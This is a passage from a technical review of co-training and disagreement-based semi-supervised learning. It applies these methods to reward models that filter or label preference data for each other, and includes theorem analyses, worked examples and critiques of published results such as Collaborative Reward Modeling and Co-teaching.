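Full independence means that P(S₂ | S₁) equals P(S₂). Weak dependence allows some combinations to be rarer than that, but if S₁ and S₂ can each occur, they must sometimes occur together. Two reward models that read the same responses don't meet this condition. Let S₁ be "the first response is longer" in one model's view, and S₂ be "the first response is shorter" in the other's. The two never occur together, so no positive κ satisfies weak dependence.

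Balcan and colleagues then proposed a much weaker condition, expansion. Each classifier is confident about some of the positive examples and has no opinion about the rest. For some ε > 0 and any two sets of confident examples, the condition is

P(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

Expansion requires that, unless both classifiers already cover everything, one can always help the other on some examples. In one of the paper's examples, each view consists of clusters, and every cluster in the first view is linked to only three in the second. A label for one page spreads to its whole cluster, then to the three linked clusters, and so on. This takes many rounds, so expansion explains why the algorithm repeats its steps. Under independence or weak dependence, a single round is enough.

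Expansion can hold even when the two views are nearly identical. In another example, the first view of each item is a list of d numbers, and the second is the same list with one randomly chosen number redrawn. Weak dependence fails here, but expansion holds with ε at least on the order of 1/d.

In exchange, Balcan and colleagues must make the strong assumption that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong". Some simple learning methods have this property. For instance, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, a classifier can draw the smallest rectangle around the known positives and leave everything outside it unlabeled. Reward models have no such guarantee, even when well calibrated.

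Balcan and colleagues also estimated what happens when a share η of the links between the views connect examples with opposite labels. Early on, the correctly covered share of the positives doubles in each stretch of rounds. The wrongly covered share of the negatives also doubles, plus η times the correct coverage. Starting from 1 percent correct coverage, no mistakes and η = 1 percent, six doublings give 64 percent correct coverage and only 1.9 percent wrong coverage. The wrong share can then double five more times, while the correct share has little room left to grow. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy peaks when the two shares sum to 100 percent, then falls. Their simulations, with conflict rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent, followed the same pattern. Co-training with imperfect classifiers therefore needs a stopping rule, and outside labels are the safest way to find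 the peak.

### Views that can't settle the label

Wang and Zhou drop the assumption that each view is sufficient. For each example, they take the probability φ that the label is positive given the view, and they define the view's insufficiency as

1 − average of |2φ − 1|

A view's insufficiency is 0 if the view always determines the label and 1 if it gives no information about the label. It equals twice the error rate of the best possible classifier for that view. If 80 percent of people prefer one response in every pair, even a view containing everything those people read has an insufficiency of 0.4, because the best possible classifier would still mispredict a randomly chosen person's label 20 percent of the time.

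One of their theorems covers the case in which at least one view labels each unlabeled example confidently. It assumes that a confident prediction from a weak classifier matches that of the best classifier for the same view. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of the two best classifiers, and d the share of examples on which they disagree. With enough data, the error after co-training is at most slightly more than

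(η₁ + η₂ + d) / 2

This limit is the share of examples that at least one of the best classifiers gets wrong. If each errs on 10 percent of examples and they disagree on 12 percent, the limit is 16 percent. In the worst case, a learner that could have reached 10 percent error from its own view also learns the mistakes that only its peer makes.

Co-training can bring each learner close to the best result for its view if we also assume that the best classifier is right wherever its view provides strong evidence. A length bias breaks this assumption when it produces confident but wrong labels.

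### Testing whether two views are independent

Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, measured how well data satisfy the original two assumptions. To test sufficiency, they trained a classifier on each view and on both together, and recorded how far accuracy fell short of 100 percent. To test independence, they took examples with the same label and tried to predict each feature of one view from the other. If the views are independent, this should work no better than always guessing the feature's most common value. On the famous web-page data, the shortfall in accuracy was 0.12 and the gain over guessing was 0.15, so both assumptions hold only roughly.

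The features of 30 standard datasets were split into two views at random, 20 times each. Co-training beat training on the labeled examples alone in 137 of the 600 splits. It always did so when the shortfall was below 0.08 and the gain over guessing was below 0.22, but only two of the datasets produced such splits.

When Du and colleagues chose the splits by taking these measurements on the fully labeled dataset, co-training did better, winning on 13 datasets, tying on 16 and losing on one. When they chose the splits from a small labeled set, it won on eight, tied on 17 and lost on five. This is a problem because people use co-training when they have few labels. Du and colleagues conclude that a small labeled set can't reliably confirm either assumption.

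A similar test could work for reward models. A developer would collect human labels for a sample of pairs, mark the ones the peer misranks, and train a copy of the learner to predict those marks from the text. If the copy does better than guessing on new pairs, the peer's mistakes follow a pattern the learner can pick up. The sample would have to be large, because a pattern that affects 1 percent of pairs appears only ten times in a thousand. A failed prediction therefore wouldn't prove that the mistakes are random.

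### Candidate views for reward models

Several kinds of variation between reward models could serve as views. The table compares them with the two assumptions.

| Source of difference | Is each view sufficient? | What can mislead both at once |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | As sufficient as the text | The text and the same training labels |
| Base models | As sufficient as the text | Features of the text that both pick up, similar pretraining |
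| Rubrics | Often not | Length or tone that raises every score |
| Annotator groups | Only for preferences the groups share | Tastes that the groups have in common |
| A judge and an exact checker | The checker's only for correctness | Rare cases that both overlook |

A random seed changes things like the order of the training examples. The models in Coste and colleagues' seed ensembles are trained on the same text and labels, so a systematic labeling error biases all of them. Different seeds can lead the models to make different accidental mistakes, but they don't create views in Blum and Mitchell's sense.

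Different base models are more promising, because pretraining affects which features a model picks up easily. One model may recognize a false claim about chemistry that another misses. But they still read the same responses, and any of them can easily detect a response's length, so whether their mistakes are independent has to be measured.

Rubrics, or written lists of criteria, come closer to providing separate descriptions of a response. One judge might score factual accuracy and another clarity. But if two answers are equally accurate, the accuracy score can't determine which one people prefer, so that view alone is insufficient. The scores may also depend on each other in unintended ways. For example, a long, confident answer can seem both more accurate and clearer than it is.

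Training one reward model on doctors' labels and another on patients' labels would keep the two groups' careless mistakes separate, but both models would still learn the tastes the groups share, such as a liking for a reassuring tone. A more basic problem arises where doctors and patients want different answers. Co-training assumes that both models are learning the same target, but a correct label for one group would then be wrong for the other.

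An exact checker provides evidence that a reader of the text doesn't have. If a judge reads a program and a checker runs it on test inputs, a persuasive comment in the code may mislead the judge but has no effect on whether the tests pass. This pairing is the closest match to pages and links. But tests can't measure whether code is readable, and the judge and the author of the tests may both forget the same unusual input. Most requests to a chatbot have no exact checker. Where one exists, it is an anchor rather than a peer, since it labels examples for the judge but isn't trained on the judge's labels.

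Dividing the text itself would imitate the web-page experiment most directly. For a math problem, one model could read only the reasoning and another only the final answer. But the two parts are related even among wrong responses, because a common misreading of the problem produces both a plausible argument and a familiar wrong answer. A learner could instead read summaries of equal length, so that a peer's length bias looks more like random noise. The summaries would have to keep whatever makes one response better than the other, including the details that a good long answer adds.

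### What remains when both models read the same text

Most reward models read the whole prompt and response, so two such models have identical views. Blum and Mitchell note that in this extreme case, unlabeled examples may give no useful information about the second classifier's task. Conditional independence also fails, so the bound that Dasgupta and colleagues derive from it does not apply.

The noise argument also needs restating, because a reward model that outputs a number is either always right or always wrong on any one pair. A learner that memorized every pair would therefore copy all of its peer's mistakes. Those mistakes can average out only if the learner treats many different pairs alike and fits what they have in common.

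Suppose peer A misranks the pair about the barking dog because of an odd association with the word "ears". Learner B has no such association, and A's labels favor the more helpful response on thousands of other pairs about advice. B can learn the general pattern from those pairs and still rank the barking pair correctly, despite A's label. B is less likely to do so if it trains on the barking pair often enough to memorize that label.

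If A prefers long answers, by contrast, the pattern covers much of the data, and B can fit it with a feature it already detects. So a peer's label can teach something new even when both models receive the same text, as long as the peer's mistakes don't form a pattern the learner can easily fit. None of the theorems about views establishes how often this happens. For the single-view case, Wang and Zhou instead assume that the two models disagree often enough relative to their error rates.

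## How much disagreement is needed when both models see the same data

Wang and Zhou analyze disagreement-based learning, in which two models label data for each other. Co-training with two views is one example, but their main theorem doesn't require separate views. The models may differ because they use different learning algorithms or settings, and the theorem depends only on how often they disagree and how often each is wrong. As in co-training, both models start from the same human labels and exchange new ones over several rounds. But here each model labels randomly chosen examples and retrains only on the human labels and the labels from the other model.

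### The useful part of a disagreement

Let e₁ be the learner's initial error rate, e₂ the peer's error rate, and k the number of peer labels per human label. Let d be the disagreement rate between the retrained learner and the original peer. Theorem 1 states that, after one round, the learner's error rate is very likely to be at most

e₁√(1 + k) − k(d − e₂)

The first term accounts for random variation in the labels, which can make a bad model look good. The second term is the benefit from the peer. When the two models disagree, the peer may be right or wrong, so Wang and Zhou subtract the peer's error rate from the disagreement rate to estimate how much useful information the peer provides.

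When there are only two possible labels, this difference has a simple meaning:

d − e₂ = P(learner wrong, peer right) − P(both wrong)

Suppose each model misranks 20 of 100 pairs, and 4 of these mistakes are shared. The models then disagree on 16 + 16 = 32 pairs. Subtracting the learner's 20 mistakes leaves 12, which equals the 16 mistakes its peer could correct minus the 4 it would confirm. The shared mistakes are subtracted because training selects the rankings that contradict the fewest labels, so a peer label that repeats one of the learner's mistakes offsets a label that corrects another.

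The square root is always less than 1 + k/2, so the bound falls below e₁ and the learner improves whenever d > e₂ + e₁/2. For the peer to improve as well, its disagreement with the original learner after retraining must exceed e₁ + e₂/2.

Both conditions apply to disagreement after the first exchange. By Theorem 2, an exchange can't increase disagreement, so the initial rate D must already satisfy

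D > max(e₁ + e₂/2, e₂ + e₁/2)

Passing this initial check isn't enough for the guarantee, because disagreement may drop below the threshold during the exchange.

### The threshold for two reward models

Wang and Zhou don't apply their condition to reward models or to correlated mistakes, but the calculation is short. If two models have the same error rate e and an error correlation of r, both are wrong on a share e² + r·e(1 − e) of pairs. They disagree on 2e(1 − e)(1 − r), and the threshold is 1.5e, so the condition becomes

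(1 − e)(1 − r) > 0.75

The left side is the share of the learner's misranked pairs that its peer ranks correctly. This share must be more than three quarters.

| Error rate of each model | Disagreement if mistakes are independent | Threshold | Error correlation must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 45% | −0.07 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 20% | 32% | 30% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 18% | 15% | 0.17 |
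| 5% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 0.21 |

If both models have a 30 percent error rate, independent mistakes don't produce enough disagreement. The models would have to share mistakes less often than chance would predict. At a 20 percent error rate, independent mistakes produce enough disagreement, but mistakes with a correlation of 0.1 do not. The reward models of Coste and colleagues, which are 60 to 75 percent accurate, would not disagree enough if their mistakes were independent or positively correlated.

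Cross-labeling may still work when the models don't meet the condition, because the condition is part of a worst-case guarantee. Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that a peer with 30 percent error can be very useful if its mistakes are independent and it provides enough labels.

The threshold is also stricter than it needs to be when peer labels are plentiful. Using the exact square root, the condition is

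d > e₂ + e₁ / (1 + √(1 + k))

With 15 peer labels per human label, the last term is e₁/5 instead of e₁/2. For two models with 30 percent error, the threshold drops from 45 to 36 percent, which the models now meet if their mistakes are independent or have a correlation of up to 0.14. As k grows, the share of the learner's mistakes that the peer must get right falls from 75 percent toward 50 percent, which is consistent with the earlier result that random mistakes average out if most labels are right. But a learner that trains mostly on its peer's labels may come to agree with the peer much more, which would make the initial disagreement rate a poorer guide.

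A strong peer can help a weak learner more easily than a weak peer can help a strong learner. Suppose an AI judge misranks 10 percent of pairs and a reward model misranks 30 percent. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 34 percent of pairs. Under the original condition, the reward model benefits from the judge if they disagree on more than 10 + 15 = 25 percent. They do, and they still would with an error correlation of up to 0.33. For the judge to benefit from the reward model, they would have to disagree on more than 30 + 5 = 35 percent, which is slightly above the actual rate. This favors one-way cross-labeling when one model is much more accurate.

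### The theorem's other assumptions

Theorem 1 also assumes that the human labels are correct and that both kinds of model could represent the right answer to every example. Preference data don't fit these assumptions well, since people often disagree about which response is better. The theorem further requires that both initial models be right more than half the time and that training find the model that contradicts the fewest labels. Developers train reward models by gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss, which isn't guaranteed to find that model.

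The assumption about the number of human labels is even harder to meet. If training chooses among |H| possible models and the guarantee may fail with probability δ, the theorem requires at least

(2 / e²) × ln(2|H| / δ)

labels, where e is the initial error rate. Consider a reward model in which training adjusts only a final layer of 4,096 weights, each stored in 16 bits. At 30 percent error, the formula calls for about a million human labels. Real reward models reach this error rate with far fewer, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to what makes a good peer than as a guarantee for any particular pair of models.

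Each model also has to choose at random which examples it labels. Wang and Zhou consider this the worst case, because a developer who trusts the models' confidence can instead select examples the models are confident about. But this could work worse than random selection if the confidence is misleading, for example because it comes from a length bias.

Models that read the same text may still disagree usefully. Wang and Zhou prove that for any two error rates a and b below one half, there are two models with those error rates whose disagreement rate lies between |a − b| and a + b. They construct the second model by choosing which of the first model's answers to reverse. Training may not find such a pair, however.

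### Why exchanging labels uses up disagreement

According to Theorem 2, when a model retrains on labels from its peer, the two will disagree no more often than before. The old model was the best fit to its old training data, so if the new model fits the enlarged data at least as well as the old one did, it must agree with the peer at least as often on the newly labeled examples. The proof extends this to all examples by assuming that the peer chose the newly labeled ones at random. The retrained model must also generalize, since a model that memorized the peer's labels might not agree with it any more often on new pairs.

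Less disagreement can mean that the models are correcting each other or that they are copying each other's mistakes. In the example with 100 pairs, each model makes 16 mistakes that the other doesn't, and both make another 4. Both end up with 4 mistakes if each learns only the other's correct rankings, and with 36 if each learns only the other's mistakes. Disagreement falls from 32 percent to zero either way, so a developer can't tell the two outcomes apart without some outside labels.

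Once the models agree on every pair, each receives the labels it would have produced itself, and the process becomes self-training. Wang and Zhou also prove that after enough rounds the models and their disagreement rate almost stop changing. This explains why experiments often show improvement for several rounds and then none. In some language-processing studies that Wang and Zhou cite, further rounds made the models worse.

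The guarantee can stop applying well before the models agree completely. Wang and Zhou show that if two models have independent views and both start at 10 percent error, the condition can hold until the error rate falls to 6.25 percent. Below that, the learner makes too few mistakes for its peer to provide as much useful information as the condition requires.

### When disagreement is only noise

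A high disagreement rate alone doesn't make a peer useful. The next table compares three peers for a learner with 20 percent error. The peers' mistakes are independent of the learner's. The learner needs a useful share above 10 percent to meet Wang and Zhou's original condition.

| Peer's error rate | Disagreement rate | Useful share (disagreement minus peer's error) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 16% |
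| 30% | 38% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last peer guesses at random. It disagrees with the learner most often but doesn't improve it, because it confirms as many of the learner's mistakes as it corrects. A developer could therefore increase disagreement by making one model worse. To tell useful disagreement from noise, the developer needs to know the error rates, which requires human labels. For instance, two independent models that are each wrong 20 percent of the time disagree on about 32 percent of cases and meet the condition. Two models that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.24 between their errors, disagree about as often but fail it.

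The same comparison of disagreement with error predicts when a majority vote helps. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define R as an ensemble's average disagreement rate divided by its members' average error rate. With two possible labels, they prove that voting lowers the error rate by a fraction between R − 1 and R, under a mild condition that excludes ensembles whose majority is wrong unusually often. For two equally accurate models, Wang and Zhou's condition corresponds to R > 1.5.

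In experiments on image, text and other data, Theisen and colleagues found that R tended to drop below 1 when the models were large enough to fit every training label, except in ensembles of decision trees. With two labels, an R below 1 means that a second model also makes more than half of the first model's mistakes. Reward models may have a higher R, since Wang, Zheng and colleagues found on HH-RLHF that they don't always fit every training label. But Theisen and colleagues' result is still a reason to doubt that different random seeds alone produce enough useful disagreement.

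Differences in confidence can be misleading too. If two models give a response a 98 and a 70 percent chance of being better, their probabilities are far apart, but both favor that response. If they give it 55 and 53 percent, their probabilities are close together but leave much more doubt about the answer. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) used simulated ensembles to compare two ways of choosing which 10 percent of cases to review. Choosing the cases where the members' probabilities differed most found fewer errors than choosing those where the average probability was most uncertain, by 13 to 65 percentage points across all 40 settings of the main simulation. A developer who can afford only a few human labels might therefore do better to use them on pairs where the reward models' average probability is close to 50 percent.

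### Letting two models label for a third

*Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) introduced a method that uses three models and needs no separate views. As *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (2018) describes it, each model first trains on a different random sample of the labeled data, drawn with replacement. If two models agree on the label of an unlabeled example, the third adds that example and label to its training data. The process stops when the models no longer change.

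Keeping only the labels that two reward models agree on helps less when the models make similar mistakes. If three reward models each have 30 percent error and their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 58 percent of pairs, and the labels they agree on are 84 percent accurate. With an error correlation of 0.5, they agree on 79 percent of pairs, but those labels are only 75 percent accurate. If their mistakes are identical, they agree on every pair, and the labels are 70 percent accurate, the same as a single model's.

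A variant called tri-training with disagreement adds an example that two models agree on only if the third model labels it differently. This uses less data, but the third model's disagreement is also evidence that the other two are wrong. In the independent case above, the accuracy of the added labels falls from 84 to 70 percent. Every added label now either corrects one of the third model's mistakes or pushes it away from a correct answer.

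*Strong Baselines* calls diversity the most important condition for both versions. Running three large models takes a lot of compute, so another variant has them share most of their network but gives each its own output layer. According to *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), this variant adds a term to the loss that keeps two of the output layers orthogonal, so they must use different combinations of the shared features. Without that term, the layers could become alike and the method could become self-training. For reward models, the term would force the two layers to use different features, but one could still detect length directly while the other detected it through the number of paragraphs.

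### Training only where two models disagree

*Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) trains two networks and updates both only on examples where their predictions differ. The labels come from the dataset, and neither network generates labels or selects them by its own estimate of which are correct.

As a network improves, wrong labels cause a growing share of its updates, and the method addresses this problem. Suppose 20 percent of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, and a network classifies 95 percent of the examples correctly. It contradicts 4 percent of the labels because it is wrong and 19 percent because the label is wrong. If it updates whenever it contradicts a label, 83 percent of its updates will push it in the wrong direction. If it instead updates only when it disagrees with a second network, and the wrong labels are spread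 evenly, the share of bad updates stays at 20 percent.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested Decoupling on photographs that a service had labeled male or female based on the person's name. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes. Ordinary training ended at 88.9 percent, while Decoupling reached about 92 percent. On a cleaner version of the data, Decoupling raised balanced accuracy from 92.8 to 93.7 percent.

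However, Decoupling trains two networks only on examples where they disagree. Identical networks therefore never update, and different networks never train on a mistake while they share it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that shared mistakes can be permanent, using a simple case in which every example depends on its own weight. If two models start with random weights, they give the same wrong answer to a quarter of the examples on average, and they never correct these mistakes, even if every label in the dataset is correct. Training both models normally before switching to Decoupling can remove many of these initial mistakes. In the photograph experiment, both networks trained normally for the first 5,000 of 30,000 steps. Any mistake that both models still share at the switch can disappear only as a side effect of training on other examples.

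### Exchanging the examples that look correctly labeled

Unlike Decoupling, *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) tries to identify which labels are wrong. It introduced the exchange of low-loss examples that Collaborative Reward Modeling later adapted to preference pairs. The exchange relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn common patterns before they memorize wrong labels. The networks start by keeping nearly every example and gradually drop more over the first ten passes through the data, until the share they drop equals the share of wrong labels, which has to be known or estimated.

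The table shows the models' accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after the researchers deliberately changed some training labels. "Random" means a wrong label could be any other digit, and "paired" means each digit had only one possible wrong label.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Decoupling | One network filtering for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.1% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
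| 50%, random | 66.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 45%, paired | 56.5% | 58.0% | 80.9% | 87.6% |

Most of the improvement came from filtering, which one network can do alone. The second network added about 1 point when the errors were random and 7 points when they were paired. Paired errors follow a pattern that a network can learn, so a network that filters its own data can come to accept them. Even with paired errors, 55 percent of the labels for each digit were right. A bias that produced mostly wrong labels for some digits would be much harder to filter out.

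Han and colleagues compare the exchange to students who check each other's exams because they overlook their own mistakes. The exchange works less well as the networks become more alike. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of small networks on MNIST ten times and measured the distance between their output probabilities. Under Co-teaching, the two networks gradually converged, although they started from different random weights and never trained on their own selections. Under Decoupling, they usually stayed apart. Once the networks converge, each selects the examples the other would have selected for itself, so Co-teaching turns into self-filtering.

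Co-teaching+ first discards the examples on which the networks agree, then exchanges low-loss examples from the rest. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it reached 41.2 percent accuracy with half of the labels randomly wrong, compared with 37.1 percent for Co-teaching. With 45 percent paired errors, it did slightly worse than Co-teaching, at 26.5 compared with 27.4 percent.

### Is disagreement necessary?

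Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, tried the opposite approach with JoCoR, which adds a loss term that pulls the two networks' predictions together and trains both networks on the examples with the lowest combined loss. They compared JoCoR with the other two methods on MNIST, using a different network from the one in Han and colleagues' experiment.

| Randomly wrong labels | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
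|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 89.8% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 58.9% | 84.9% |

Co-teaching+ did badly when 80 percent of the labels were wrong, which Wei and colleagues attribute to too few examples being left after both filters. JoCoR did best in every row, so keeping two networks apart isn't necessary for filtering random errors. But JoCoR needs labels from outside the networks, which limit what the networks can agree on, and two reward models that wrote all their own labels would have no such limit.

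The results for Co-teaching+ may also depend on the number of classes. Suppose 25 percent of the labels are wrong, models A and B are each 80 percent accurate, and all the mistakes are independent. A gives B only the examples where the two models disagree and A agrees with the label. With ten classes, about 4 percent of these labels are wrong, because A's prediction rarely matches a wrong label. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so A's agreement with the label and B's disagreement cancel out, and 25 percent of the labels B receives are wrong, the same share as in the unfiltered data.

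If A also gave B the undisputed pairs whose labels A agrees with, only 8 percent of the labels would be wrong. But B already ranks those pairs as labeled, so training on them would change B only slightly and couldn't correct its ranking of them.

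## Experiments in which models select or write training labels for each other

In Collaborative Reward Modeling, two reward models filter each other's training data by keeping the pairs with the lowest loss. Zhang and colleagues chose this criterion after an experiment on HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss and another on all the pairs, then used each to train a policy. On helpfulness prompts, the policy from the low-loss half won 40.7 percent of comparisons with reference answers and lost 21.6 percent. The policy from the full data won 32.0 percent and lost 25.0 percent.

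Before each of its two passes through the data, the method also sorts all the pairs by how far a model scores the labeled winner above the loser, largest gap first. This easy-to-hard ordering should keep the two models at a similar level, since a weaker model would make poor selections for the other. After training, Zhang and colleagues keep only the model that does better on held-out pairs.

### How much the peer contributes

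In the main experiment, both reward models start from Llama-3.2-3B and train on HH-RLHF with 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels flipped at random. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filtering for itself | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model with the ordering, no filtering | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
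| Two models filtering for each other, no ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

With 40 percent of labels flipped, the full method beats standard training by 9.94 points, but one model can get most of this gain alone. The ordering adds 7.1 points, and the peer's filtering then adds 2.9. If the filtering is added first, it contributes 7.8 points and the ordering only 2.1.

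Filtering by a peer also beats filtering by the model itself, as we would expect from confirmation bias. With 40 percent of labels flipped, peer filtering scores 4.7 points higher even without the ordering. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the self-filtering model used the ordering too. If it did, self-filtering lowered its accuracy, because the ordering alone scored higher at every noise level.

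Adding peer filtering to the ordering gains 3.9 points with no flips, 3.6 with 20 percent of labels flipped and 2.9 with 40 percent. If the peer helped by removing the flipped labels, this gain should grow with the number of flips, so it is less clear that the peer helps in that way. HH-RLHF's own labeling errors could explain some of the gain on unflipped data, but not why the gain shrinks.

The ordering should even make flips harder to filter out, because it collects flipped pairs in the last batches while the method drops the same share of every batch. Suppose 40 of 100 labels are flipped and the filter drops 30 percent of each batch. On shuffled data, a perfect filter would leave 10 wrong labels among 70, or 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that flips make up 78 percent of the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss under a standard model. If the same holds for the last 40 of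 100 sorted pairs, they contain 31 wrong labels, of which the filter can remove at most 12. At least 27 percent of the remaining labels would then be wrong. Since accuracy still rose when they added the ordering, it must help in some way other than cleaning the labels.

The results also depend on how much each model discards. With 40 percent of the labels flipped, dropping 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of each batch gave accuracies of 69.76, 73.61, 74.36 and 69.79. Dropping 40 percent, which matches the share of flipped labels, did worse than the ordering with no filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the noise rate by having people or a stronger model relabel 5 percent of the data, but in these results even a perfect estimate wouldn't directly give the best share to drop.

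Having two models isn't enough to produce the gain. On unflipped data, an ensemble of two separately trained reward models scored 68.79, while the two peers scored 76.42 and 77.63 individually. However, the ensemble did not use the ordering, which may account for part of the gap, since one model with the ordering scored 73.72. The peers' lead over the ensemble was smaller on three other tests of reward models, from −0.2 to 3.9 points.

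Another comparison used roughly equal amounts of training computation. Two peers based on Qwen-3B scored 77.22, compared with 72.96 for a single Qwen-7B under standard training. The peers used slightly more computation (2.60 times that of one Qwen-3B, versus 2.33 times for the Qwen-7B). Here too, the larger model might have done better with the ordering.

### Gains in reasoning, losses elsewhere

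The overall score hides large differences between RewardBench's categories. These are the results for HH-RLHF with 40 percent of the labels flipped.

| Category | Standard | Full method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.43 | 85.20 | +3.77 |
| Chat Hard | 44.08 | 34.92 | −9.16 |
| Safety | 71.19 | 68.87 | −2.32 |
| Reasoning | 72.49 | 86.15 | +13.66 |
| Overall, as reported | 64.42 | 74.36 | +9.94 |
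| Plain average of the categories | 67.3 | 68.8 | +1.5 |

The reported overall score isn't a plain average of the four categories. With equal weights, the method's advantage on the noisiest labels falls from 9.9 points to 1.5, which is smaller than the 5.0 points it would have on unflipped data. Its lead over standard training on held-out HH-RLHF pairs also shrinks with noise, from 4.3 points with no flips to 1.1 points (61.12 percent compared with 59.99) at 40 percent flips.

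Other training data produced losses too. With unflipped labels from UltraFeedback, the method raised Reasoning from 74.73 to 84.30 but lowered Safety from 68.71 to 56.29. With 40 percent of the labels in the Skywork-Reward dataset flipped, it gained 17 points in Reasoning and lost about 5 in Chat Hard. (The standard model's scores for UltraFeedback at 40 percent flips repeat its HH-RLHF scores at 0 percent exactly, probably by mistake, so that comparison is unusable.)

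The drops in scores on Chat Hard, which tends to reward shorter answers, could come from a bias both peers share. If both models learn early that longer answers usually win, a correct label that favors the shorter answer has a high loss under either model, and both filters are likely to discard it. Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and Chat Hard scores did not fall in every experiment.

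### Does a different model family make a better peer?

Zhang and colleagues also paired models of different sizes and families on unflipped HH-RLHF. The table compares each mixed pair's result with the better result from pairing either member with a second copy of its own base model.

| Mixed pair | Score | Better same-model pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B and Qwen-3B | 78.76 | 77.63 | +1.13 |
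| Qwen-3B and Llama-8B | 82.16 | 81.23 | +0.93 |
| Llama-8B and Qwen-7B | 85.12 | 86.17 | −1.05 |
| Llama-3B and Qwen-7B | 81.98 | 86.17 | −4.19 |
| Llama-3B and Llama-8B | 79.24 | 81.23 | −1.99 |
| Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B | 82.38 | 86.17 | −3.79 |

Pairs of models from different families beat the better same-model pair in two of four cases, by about one point each time. Two peers from the same run can differ by as much; one pair scored 76.42 and 77.63. Two copies of Qwen-7B produced the highest score overall.

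The peer's quality seems to matter more than its family. Qwen-7B's pairs scored higher with stronger peers, from about 82 with a 3-billion-parameter peer to 85.12 with Llama-8B and 86.17 with another Qwen-7B. Llama-8B gained 2.9 points more from Qwen-3B than from Llama-3B, but Qwen-3B is also the more accurate of the two under standard training. The two small peers helped Qwen-7B almost equally. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the paired models made the same mistakes, so these results can't show whether less correlated errors helped.

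### Why random flips are easy to catch

Zhang and colleagues added only random noise, and a reward model can average out random flips as long as most labels are right. Among the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss after training on the flipped data, 83 percent were flips for the two-model method, compared with 78 percent for a standard model and 40 percent for a random choice of pairs. A single model could therefore find most of the flips without a peer.

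Filtering can raise the share of wrong labels when the errors are systematic. Suppose the shorter answer is better in half of the pairs, and the labels wrongly favor the longer answer in 70 percent of those. If all the other labels are right, 35 percent of all labels are wrong. Two reward models trained on this data could both learn that the longer answer always wins. If each then drops every pair whose label contradicts this rule, it drops 15 percent of the data, all of it correctly labeled, and the share of wrong labels rises from 35 to 41 percent. If the 35 percent of wrong labels were instead random flips, a peer that had learned the true preferences would drop only wrong labels.

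A simple, direct test would flip the same number of labels by a rule, such as always favoring the longer answer, and compare peer filtering with self-filtering. Giving the rule-based errors to only one of the two models would show whether the other corrects them or learns them. No study of reward models that filter or label for each other seems to have run either test.

### Replacing human labels with a vote

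Researchers can also use a group of reward models to reverse a label instead of discarding the pair. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues) did this with HH-RLHF, but its ten reward models had all trained on the labels they were used to check.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested this approach and a vote by six public reward models that had not been trained on the data. To measure the effect on policies rather than reward models, they trained Llama3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference pairs without a separate reward model, and scored its responses with another reward model. In the table, a label is "outvoted" if at least four of the six models contradict it.

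| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove outvoted pairs | Flip outvoted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs whose labels were outvoted by the committee of reward models helped on all four datasets, but flipping those labels helped only on HH-RLHF. Flipping every outvoted label replaces the dataset's labels with the committee's, except where the vote is tied. On the other three datasets, the policy therefore did worse with the committee's labels than with the original ones.

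Label error rates may explain this. HH-RLHF has far more wrong labels than UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF, by Cleanlab's estimate. Suppose 1.4 percent of a dataset's labels are wrong, as estimated for PKU-SafeRLHF, and a committee misjudges 10 percent of pairs independently of those errors. Flipping the outvoted labels would raise the share of wrong labels to about 10 percent. Removing those pairs would lower it to about 0.2 percent but discard 11 percent of the data. A committee can therefore be useful as a filter even if it is less accurate than the labels it checks.

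Some of Yeh and Li's other results are harder to explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing all outvoted pairs raised the score from 6.32 without cleaning to 8.48, but removing only the pairs that all six models voted against lowered it to 3.27. The scores also come from a reward model, which may share some of the committee's preferences. As a check, GPT-4o compared the policies with those trained on uncleaned data. Policies trained after removal won or tied 65 to 77 percent of the time, and those trained after flipping 50 to 70 percent.

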